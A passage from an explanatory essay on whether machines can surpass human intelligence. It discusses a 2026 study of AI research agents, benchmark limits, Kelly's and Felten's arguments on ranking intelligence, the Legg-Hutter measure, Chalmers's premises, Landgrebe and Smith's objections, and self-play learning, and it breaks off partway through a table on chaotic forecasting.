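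The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired the rented computers when they crashed. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' problem was mostly poor judgement. They began with reasonable ideas that resembled those of the original researchers, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. In response, they added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page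 limit.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models have appeared since. The study is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but little evidence about how long the weakness will last.

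### Scores and versatility

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A high score shows peak performance under chosen conditions, much like *Lightning*'s time on a road set aside for robots. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify precisely, grade automatically and optimise for. Ordinary work often has none of these properties. Much of the difficulty in the research projects was deciding what to test and when to give up on an idea, which a benchmark usually settles in advance.

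Kapoor and colleagues note that benchmarks can also underestimate AI, because testers often allow it little time or money. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a change in test conditions can affect results.

AI does best at tasks that are easy to score because developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and less well when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Physical machines improved where someone paid for the improvement, and for mental tasks it also helps if the results are easy to check.

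Board games show the difference between a high score and versatility. Specialised programs play chess far better than any person. But Kirgis and colleagues report that when Epoch AI gave several leading models of 2026 a complex board game and let them keep notes, the models didn't improve over 30 attempts, though most people would expect to learn something from that many games.

### Better evidence than cranes

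Chess, mathematics and persuasion are mental tasks, so critics can't dismiss machines' success at them, as they might with cranes, by saying that thinking is a different kind of thing from lifting. Anyone who believes that brains do something no computer can do now has to say which tasks depend on it, and there are far fewer candidates than there were in 1950. Chess also shows that machines can become much better than the best human. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 2 percent against the best program of 2020.

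The newer systems also differ from cranes in the range of tasks they can do. Every physical machine in this history had a narrow job, and so did Deep Blue. But Claude Opus 4.6, the model that outdid the canvassers, had also built and published an iPhone app in an earlier test by Kapoor and colleagues. Doing many tasks is a step from narrow towards broad superiority, which would require one model to do nearly all of them better than people.

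The evidence for step 3 is therefore strong for tasks with a clear measure of success, but much weaker for work like choosing a research question or recognising a dead end. Step 3 also treats intelligence as a single capacity that a system can have more or less of. Surpassing people at separate tasks, however many, is not enough to show that intelligence works this way.

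## Whether intelligence can be ranked like strength or speed

Speed has a unit, so "faster than a human" has a clear meaning. Anyone can measure a car and a runner in kilometres per hour and calculate how many times as fast the car is. The winner may depend on the distance, as with the racehorse and the *Rocket*, but once people agree on a distance, they can settle the question by timing both.

Intelligence has no unit of measurement. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of most people at hard mathematics but behind them on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and measuring either skill more precisely wouldn't show whether it is more intelligent than a person. If nothing could show this, step 3 of the argument is doubtful, because it treats intelligence as a capacity that machines could have more of than people do.

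### Kelly's squirrel

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks intelligence can't be ranked like strength or speed. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, he answers five common assumptions about superhuman AI with five "heresies". Two of them concern ranking. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, and that human minds are not general-purpose.

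Kelly argues against the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and AI louder still. He compares it to the old idea of an evolutionary ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He also asks how anyone would rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI systems to have similar mixes of strengths and weaknesses. Some will solve problems that people can't, and people will want to call them smarter, but he thinks "different" is the right word for them.

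Kelly bases his case against general-purpose minds on trade-offs. Human thinking evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds. An engineer can build a mind that, like a Swiss army knife, does many things tolerably, but specialised minds will do each of them better.

Kelly also compares AI with physical machines, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of AISafety.info's. He writes that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun people, outlift them and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of AI.

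That prediction is clear, which weakens his claim about meaninglessness. If a machine could beat an average person at everything, we could fairly call it "smarter than that person." Kelly may be right that nobody will ever build such a machine, but the phrase would still have a meaning.

The point about trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because it compares a general machine with specialised ones, when the question is how it compares with people. Chess programs beat language models at chess, but they also beat every human. Trade-offs also hold only between designs with similar technology and resources. A modern phone calculates faster, plays better chess and translates more accurately than the 1985 machines that did only one of these tasks.

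Someone can agree with Kelly about human minds and still expect AI to surpass them. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion in late 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. But LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that developers aim for specialised AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Such a system might learn any job without being good at all of them at once, much as a gifted child could become a violinist or a surgeon but probably not both.

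The best evidence for a single dimension, which Kelly doesn't discuss, comes from tests of people. Those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter review the debate in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). One rival theory had seven primary abilities and another had 120. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

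But a pattern among people need not hold among machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a program made only of separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else. IQ tests work for people partly because human brains aren't built that way.

### Felten's centre fielder

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He says the five heresies are "all fine", but that superintelligence could exist even if all of them were true, since it only has to outperform people, not resemble them or be unlimited.

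Felten says he has no informed opinion on whether human intelligence is a single dimension. He observes that AI developers had so far built separate solutions to separate problems, but he leaves open whether a single capability will one day outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. He flatly rejects the argument that ranking intelligence is meaningless because it has many dimensions.

Felten's example is baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every centre fielder in the major leagues beats Felten at each of these skills, so we can say they are all vastly better at the job without deciding how many metres of throwing are worth a second of running.

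Felten expects machines to overtake people on one dimension of intelligence after another, with no single date for the change. Until machines lead on every dimension, they will be better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others, as was already the case when he wrote. We can't use his example to decide who is smarter during that period, just as we couldn't use it to rank two professionals if one threw better and the other hit better.

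A reader commented on the post that everyone knows which skills make a good centre fielder, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. This is a fair objection to comparing underlying abilities. Comparing results on tasks, such as proving a theorem or planning a journey, avoids the objection because it doesn't require knowing which abilities produced the results, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

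### Ranking without a scale

The relation in Felten's example is called *dominance*. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well at every task and better at one or more. In this invented example, each agent has a score out of 100 on three tasks.

| Task | Person | Specialist program | General program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Planning deliveries | 50 | 40 | 70 |
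| Learning a new game | 80 | 20 | 90 |

The general program dominates the person because it is better at all three tasks. The specialist program can't be ranked this way against either of them, because it is better than both at mathematics and worse than both at the other two tasks.

Dominance depends only on the order within each row, so the rows don't need a common unit. An examiner could replace the mathematics scores with their squares, or score the deliveries in litres of fuel saved, and the general program would still beat the person in every row.

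Dominance is a demanding standard, though, because a single exception rules it out. People don't dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns, yet hardly anyone doubts that people are more intelligent. In everyday use, being smarter seems to mean doing better at nearly everything that matters.

The definition of superintelligence used here has the same form, because "nearly all mental tasks of interest" is a chosen list with a few exceptions allowed. It therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, and neither does step 3. The definition is strict, though, because it compares a system with the best human at each task, and these are usually different people. A system could outdo each individual person at nearly every task and still not meet the definition.

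Intelligence has no unit, so nobody can say how much more intelligent one agent is than another. An engine can have a thousand times the power of a person, but "a thousand times smarter than a human" has no agreed meaning. Even chess ratings don't support such ratios. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is about 3.6 times a beginner's 800, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that ratio without changing any predicted result, because the Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings.

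METR's time horizon is a length of time, so one model's horizon can be twice another's. Kelly wrote in 2017 that the experts he had asked knew of no measure on which AI was improving exponentially, and the time horizon is now such a measure. But it comes mostly from software tasks, so when it doubles, that doesn't mean intelligence has doubled.

### Ships and lamp posts

On 1 April 2017, three weeks before Kelly's essay, nine researchers published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a spoof paper arguing that no machine can ever be larger than a person. Each of its seven arguments is a familiar objection to superhuman AI, with intelligence replaced by size. One of the nine was the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Kelly names among the experts who take superhuman AI seriously.

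One of the seven arguments in "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" parodies Kelly's argument about intelligence by applying it to size. The paper claims that nobody has defined "human-level largeness", which could mean height, weight, volume or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and that any machine will therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that lamp posts appear to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

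Size can be measured by length, width, height or weight, and a container ship exceeds a person in all of them. It is therefore wrong to infer that nothing can exceed people in a quality just because that quality has no single measure. One counterexample is enough to show that this form of argument is invalid, even if intelligence is not like size.

Ships are larger than people on nearly every measure because measures of size tend to rise together. If a shipbuilder doubles the length, width and height of a hull, its volume grows eightfold. Mental skills aren't tied together by geometry, and a programmer can make a chess program a hundred times faster without improving its French. Deep Blue was far better than people at chess but worse at other mental tasks. The example of ships therefore gives no reason to expect that AI will surpass people on nearly every mental measure. Whether later systems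 do so depends on how skills go together in machines.

Another spoof argument is that no machine could ever be larger than that same machine together with a human, so researchers should do further work on stilts. The serious version is that a person working with an AI will always outperform the AI alone, so AI can only ever supplement human intelligence. In chess, a person working with a computer did outperform the computer alone for a while after computers had beaten the champion.

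The parody succeeds completely against this objection. A 100,000-tonne ship with a sailor on board weighs more than the ship alone, by less than one part in a million, but the ship is still larger than the sailor. Similarly, even if human help always improved an AI's work, the AI could still be far better than the human. The comparison with size even favours the objection, because a passenger always adds weight, whereas a person who overrules a chess program may make it play worse. Whether it would be fairer to compare AI with people who use machines is a separate question.

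### An average over every environment

When no agent dominates, averaging the scores still produces a ranking, but someone has to decide how much each task counts. These are the averages for the three agents in the earlier example.

| Weights for mathematics, deliveries and games | Person | Specialist program | General program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 57 | 50 | 73 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 45 | 78 | 64 |
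| 10%, 10%, 80% | 73 | 29 | 85 |

The specialist comes last when all three tasks count equally and first when mathematics counts for most of the total. The general program beats the person in every row, and would with any other weights, because it scores higher than the person on all three tasks.

Sport has the same problem in the decathlon, where a scoring table converts times and distances into points. On the table used in 1984, the best performances of Daley Thompson and Jürgen Hingsen were worth 8,798 points each. A new table the following year raised Thompson's score to 8,847 and Hingsen's to 8,832, making Thompson the sole world record holder although neither man's results had changed.

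Legg and Hutter tried to find weights that didn't depend on anyone's taste. From a collection of more than 70 definitions, they distilled the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to the working sense used here. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it among the main definitions that it compares. In *Universal Intelligence*, they turned it into a formula:

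intelligence = sum, over all environments, of 2^(−complexity) × expected reward.

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. The total reward in each one is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe. An environment's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

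Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Test-setters mark 58 wrong, even though it is consistent with the first four numbers.

Legg and Hutter's measure rewards versatility and gives little credit for excelling at one thing. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked, picks the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. They don't know where a human would rank, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score as well as people, because so much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information.

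They leave efficiency out on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Strength works the same way, since a crane doesn't become weaker by burning more fuel.

The result still depends on how much weight each problem gets. Some critics cited a theorem that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their formula gives simpler problems more weight. That is a good answer, but it means the formula can rank one agent above another only because it favors simplicity.

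Simplicity in turn depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another, and the weights change accordingly. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the language itself was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

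Someone could choose a language that gives, say, 99.9 percent of the weight to one environment. In that environment, an agent that does nothing on its first move receives full reward forever, and an agent that makes any other first move never receives any. The idle agent then scores over 0.999 out of 1, however badly it does elsewhere, while an agent that acts on its first move scores under 0.001, even if it excels everywhere else. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, and no engineer would use one. But they report that the search for a neutral definition of a natural language has failed so far, and conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

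Leike and Hutter prove that if the list of tests includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other, because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Dominance can therefore rank agents only on a limited list. The words "of interest" in the definition of superintelligence matter because they limit the list, excluding, for example, a test that rewards people for sitting still.

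Nobody can use the formula to compare Astra with a mathematician, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness describe the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

Kelly is therefore right that intelligence has no neutral scale, at least so far. But a purpose can determine how much each ability should count. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system knows which mistakes would harm patients, so it can rank the candidates without a theory of intelligence. "More intelligent" is more like "a better athlete" than like "faster". People can disagree about which of two decathletes is better, but not if one beats the other in all ten events.

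### Whether submarines swim

Many people would object to comparing only results, on the grounds that a machine can produce the right answers without understanding them and so isn't really intelligent, however high it scores. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this sort of dispute was idle. In a 1984 lecture, *The threats to computing science*, he said that Turing's question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim".

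English speakers say that aircraft fly but not that submarines swim, and this choice of verb has no bearing on how deep a submarine can dive. Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. He was complaining that such speculation had confused his field, though the remark is sometimes taken as support for machine intelligence. In the same lecture, he attacked as dogma the belief that "whatever we can do, machines can do it better and cheaper".

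Philosophers have developed a more serious version of the objection. John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. People outside the room think they are corresponding with someone who understands the language, but the man doesn't understand what he is writing. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table.

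Block's table could never be built. If a speaker has only ten sensible choices for each next word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses well therefore has to do something cleverer than look up its replies. But Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible, and Searle's doesn't depend on a table.

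Legg and Hutter reply to both philosophers that they care about what a system can do. Their measure already counts understanding if it affects performance in some situation, and otherwise understanding makes no difference to their aim of building powerful machines. They take the same view of consciousness, without denying that it exists.

The parody makes a similar point with its "hard problem of largeness". It argues that machines will never *truly* be large, because even a machine bigger than a person could never be large in the way someone can be "larger than life". The joke works because this second sense of "large" is only a figure of speech. Understanding, however, might be a real property that people have and a symbol-shuffling machine lacks, and Searle argues that it is. The parody assumes he is wrong without refuting him. It does show that a machine need not be large in every sense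 to have the effects of a large object.

People who say a system "doesn't understand" are sometimes predicting that it will fail when conditions change, perhaps because it has learned shortcuts. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Such a prediction can be tested by changing the rules, and a system that fails the test lacks some of the versatility that superintelligence requires.

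Several of the conclusions people draw from the argument depend only on how well a machine performs. Wiener's clerk loses her job to a machine that processes invoices cheaply enough, even if the machine doesn't know what an invoice is. The same is true of Hendrycks's warning that AI systems could outcompete people, since a competitor can win without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

Other conclusions do depend on what, if anything, goes on inside the machine. High scores alone can't establish that switching off an AI would wrong it, or that it deserves blame for a bad decision. Butler called machines humanity's successors. If machines that outperformed people at everything but had no experiences replaced us, they could do all the work, but nobody would be left to enjoy the results.

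## What could stop machines at or below human intelligence

Machines became stronger than people because the limits on muscle were biological. An animal has to grow its muscles, feed them and carry them around, but physics allows an engine to be a million times as powerful. If similar limits hold back the brain, engineers may be able to build minds well beyond it. But machine intelligence could also stop near the human level, either because nobody can reproduce what brains do or because there is little room to do better.

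### What brains prove

The main reason to think that machines can reach the human level is that brains already have, and brains are physical objects. AI Impacts (2022) turns this into a longer argument for superhuman AI, with three conclusions that build on one another:

- Superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible. Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit, and artificial minds would have some advantages over them.
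- People can very likely build it. If something is physically possible, that strongly suggests people can make it, and existing AI already does many of the things that human minds do.
- Someone will probably build it, because it would be worth so much money.

For the first premise, AI Impacts relies on the whole population of human brains, which together can do any task as well as the most proficient person. One brain wouldn't prove that one machine could do this, because no single brain can do every job as well as the best person at that job. AI Impacts also defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which has to be a single system.

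Machines smarter than humans could also be physically possible but beyond people's ability to build. AI Impacts gives the example of how water moved over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes. That movement was physically possible, because it happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it exactly. They would have to know where all the water was, and the smallest mistake would grow until the copy looked nothing like the original.

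AI Impacts thinks these difficulties don't apply to superhuman AI but says little about why. One good reason is that building such an AI doesn't require copying a particular brain, just as a landscape gardener can build a waterfall without knowing the path of any drop at Niagara.

### Skulls, food and slow nerves

Artificial minds have advantages mostly because engineers don't face the limits that evolution did. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of a resting body's power use. A 10-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 500,000 brains. Even if computers needed a thousand times as much energy as brains for the same thinking, the data centre could still do the thinking of 500 brains.

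Brains also have slow parts. AI Impacts quotes a comparison in which neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about 2 billion times, roughly ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres per second, about a millionth of the speed of light. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, puts nerve speed lower, at 75 metres per second, so light is four million times as fast.

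The brain makes up for slow parts by using tens of billions of them at once, so these ratios don't measure intelligence. By the estimates given earlier, it does between a hundredth and a hundred times as many calculations per second as one B200 chip. The speed of each part matters most when every step of a problem depends on the one before. Neurons firing 200 times a second can complete only 100 such steps in half a second, while a 2-gigahertz chip can complete a billion.

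It is harder to say how much a mind would gain without these limits. Engineers could get more power from a waterwheel by building a larger one, but a larger brain does not always make a more intelligent animal. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, yet elephants don't do mathematics. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful account of how much room there is above the human level. The best evidence comes from tasks at which machines already far surpass people, such as chess.

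### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted to show opponents of superintelligence exactly what they would have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the case into three premises:

- *Equivalence*: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
- *Extension*: if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
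- *Amplification*: if there is, there will soon be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise to cover a disaster, a ban or a loss of interest. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

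Chalmers gives two arguments that machines can match human intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

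An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. Our own existence is poor evidence against this, because only an intelligent species can consider the question, however rarely such species evolve. An opponent might also agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that brains use quantum processes no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes, since his argument doesn't require AI to be a computer.

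If machines reached the human level and stopped there, the extension premise would be false. Chalmers defends the premise by arguing that people will probably create AI with an *extendible* method, one that is easy to improve. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a perfect copy of an average brain is only an average brain. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method after it first works.

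Chalmers considers whether human intelligence could be a maximum, either the highest level any system can reach or a local maximum, where every small change lowers intelligence even though very different designs could be more intelligent. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit. He also doubts that designers would get stuck at a local maximum, because intelligence can vary in so many ways and designers can make large changes as well as small ones.

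Amplification is the most speculative of the three premises. It depends on more intelligent systems being proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how this could fail, a 10 percent improvement leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would level off about 21 percent above where it began, so machines would pass people but stall not far above them. The percentages are only illustrative, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

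### A brain that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that machines will even reach human-level intelligence. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument that no computer can reproduce everything a brain does, because computers can only run mathematical models and mathematics can model the brain only partially. Landgrebe and Smith attribute this limit to the brain being a complex system, whose parts affect one another and whose behaviour depends on its surroundings and keeps evolving. In their view, faster computers wouldn't help, because they would still lack a complete model.

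Much of their argument concerns *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to over $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

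Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Developers train a system on one set of examples and test it on similar ones, so a good test result is a reliable guide to later performance only if later cases are also similar. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so no training data can represent it.

The gamble doesn't establish this, because a program that knows the rule can calculate both averages and decline to play. So a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion depends on how good a model of the brain people could ever obtain and how good it would need to be.

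Critics of Landgrebe and Smith sometimes cite the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith, who don't claim that the mind is non-physical, answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could use it without the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a convincing answer to anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers asks only for approximately the same behaviour.

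The computer scientist William Rapaport makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes between saying that nobody knows how to model the brain and saying that nobody ever could. The stronger claim needs a proof, like the one showing that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, and Landgrebe and Smith don't have one. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, and people later invented it.

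Rapaport also doubts that AI needs such an accurate model. People drive and hold conversations with incomplete knowledge and make mistakes, and a machine only has to do about as well as they do. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a blog post about the book, adds that people created the internet and the global economy without being able to model either accurately. A commenter objects that the real issue is the lack of representative data, but suspects that an approximate model of human intelligence might be enough.

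Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates the real weather only partially. The comparison can also support the opposing view. A weather simulation run two months ahead will get the date of nearly every storm wrong but still produce realistic storms. Similarly, an artificial scientist would need only to produce realistic scientific reasoning, without predicting what a particular chemist will say on a given day.

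The brain is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that it responds well to unfamiliar, non-ergodic situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. A physical system can therefore be intelligent, and evolution produced one without using any mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a computer can't learn to do the same. They expect AI to fail whenever a sequence of text is absent from its training material. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with that prediction, though people still did better under standard conditions. Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks, but they concede that flawed tests don't prove AI impossible.

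### Kelly's wet brains

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly accepts that a computer with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation a brain does, but he argues that real thinking also depends on speed. If a computer simulated a brain at a thousandth of its natural speed, one second of thought would take nearly 17 minutes. Kelly concludes that only something very like brain tissue can think in a very human way at a useful speed. He adds that such tissue would be extremely expensive to make, and that the more closely it resembled a real brain, the less sense it would make to build it, since people can already produce a human in nine months.

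This is a good argument against building artificial humans, but not against building machines that outperform people. Kelly himself expects silicon minds to think differently from people and regards this as their main benefit. Engineers didn't have to make feathers cheaply before they could build an airliner. The nine months also cover only pregnancy, and a scientist takes about 25 years to raise and educate. That produces one scientist, whereas a developer can copy a trained program onto as many computers as are available to run it.

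Cost could still stop machines in practice if running one were more expensive than paying a person. Electricity alone probably won't cost that much. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $1 an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Chips would add to that, possibly a lot, but their cost per calculation has fallen for decades.

### Learning from people

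Language models first learn to predict the next word in text, most of it written by people. A model that imitated this text perfectly would reproduce human mistakes along with human knowledge, so language models might stop improving near the human level.

A machine that imitates people can still exceed any one of them. It can learn tax law from some people and organic chemistry from others, and it can cancel out individual errors. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if most of them share a misconception, the majority answer will repeat it.

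Systems can avoid this limit by learning from results instead of from people. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the program that beat Ke Jie, trained without any human games. Google DeepMind gave it the rules of Go, and it began by playing at random. On each turn, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search used those estimates to explore what might happen next. The search usually found better moves than the network picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had found and to predict the winner of each game more accurately, which made the next search better. The program played against itself, so it always had an opponent of its own strength, and it played about 29 million games in 40 days.

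DeepMind also trained a similar network on games between strong human players. That network was better at predicting human moves but worse at Go.

The same approach worked in chess. *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Notre Dame, describes a 100-game match between AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, and the leading chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its judgement about which positions to examine must therefore have been much better, and no person had taught it that judgement.

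Self-play works in Go because the computer can simulate the game perfectly, each move takes very little computation, and the rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming have some of these advantages, because a computer can check many of the answers. Biology has fewer. A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would need almost 800 years to run 29 million. Kelly says nobody can work out ageing by thinking about the existing literature, because the data aren't there yet.

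Simulations can replace some experiments. An engineer can test thousands of bridge designs on a computer before building one, but only because the equations for steel and concrete are accurate. In fields without such equations, Landgrebe and Smith's concern about missing models is much stronger.

Developers can also use human judgement as the score. A machine trained this way could still somewhat exceed the human level, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. Most people can tell that a joke is funny without being able to write it. But the method can't reward an improvement that the judges fail to notice, and it may reward answers that only sound good.

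None of this rules out superhuman performance at research or management. People learn to do both from slow, ambiguous feedback, so such learning is possible. A machine would have to learn far more from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero did, or carry over skills from fields where answers are easy to check. As of mid-2026, those skills seem to have carried over only in part, since the research agents handled all the engineering but chose their experiments badly.

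### Noughts and crosses and the weather

Some tasks leave no room for superhuman results. Two careful adults playing noughts and crosses will always draw, and a superintelligence would also draw against either of them. AI Impacts gives everyday examples, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. People already get most of the possible value from these tasks, although a machine could do them faster or more cheaply.

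Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum, since every physical quantity we know of is finite. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, a blog by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, answers a similar argument by saying that intelligence, like speed, could have a limit far above the human level. Nothing can travel faster than light, but light is about 24 million times as fast as Usain Bolt, which leaves plenty of room for faster machines.

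Hoel, like Kelly, thinks trade-offs will prevent superintelligence. He compares it to an organism that would be fitter than every other species in every environment, tougher than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such a creature, because adapting to one environment makes an animal worse suited to others. He first made this argument in 2017. He later added that single AI systems had become good at many different tasks and that he now expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but still not superintelligence.

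The same reader replies that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a point beyond which improving any ability worsens another, but people could be far from it.

Other limits apply to every possible machine. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, notes that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer) can compute. If brains are physical, they have the same limits, so neither limit explains why a machine would fall short of a person.

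Chaotic systems limit forecasting for everyone. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and before long the new weather bore no resemblance to the old. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days:

error after *t* days = starting error × 2^(*t* ÷ 2).

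Suppose also that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4°C. Better measurements then extend it as follows.

| Starting error | Doublings until the forecast is useless | Useful range |
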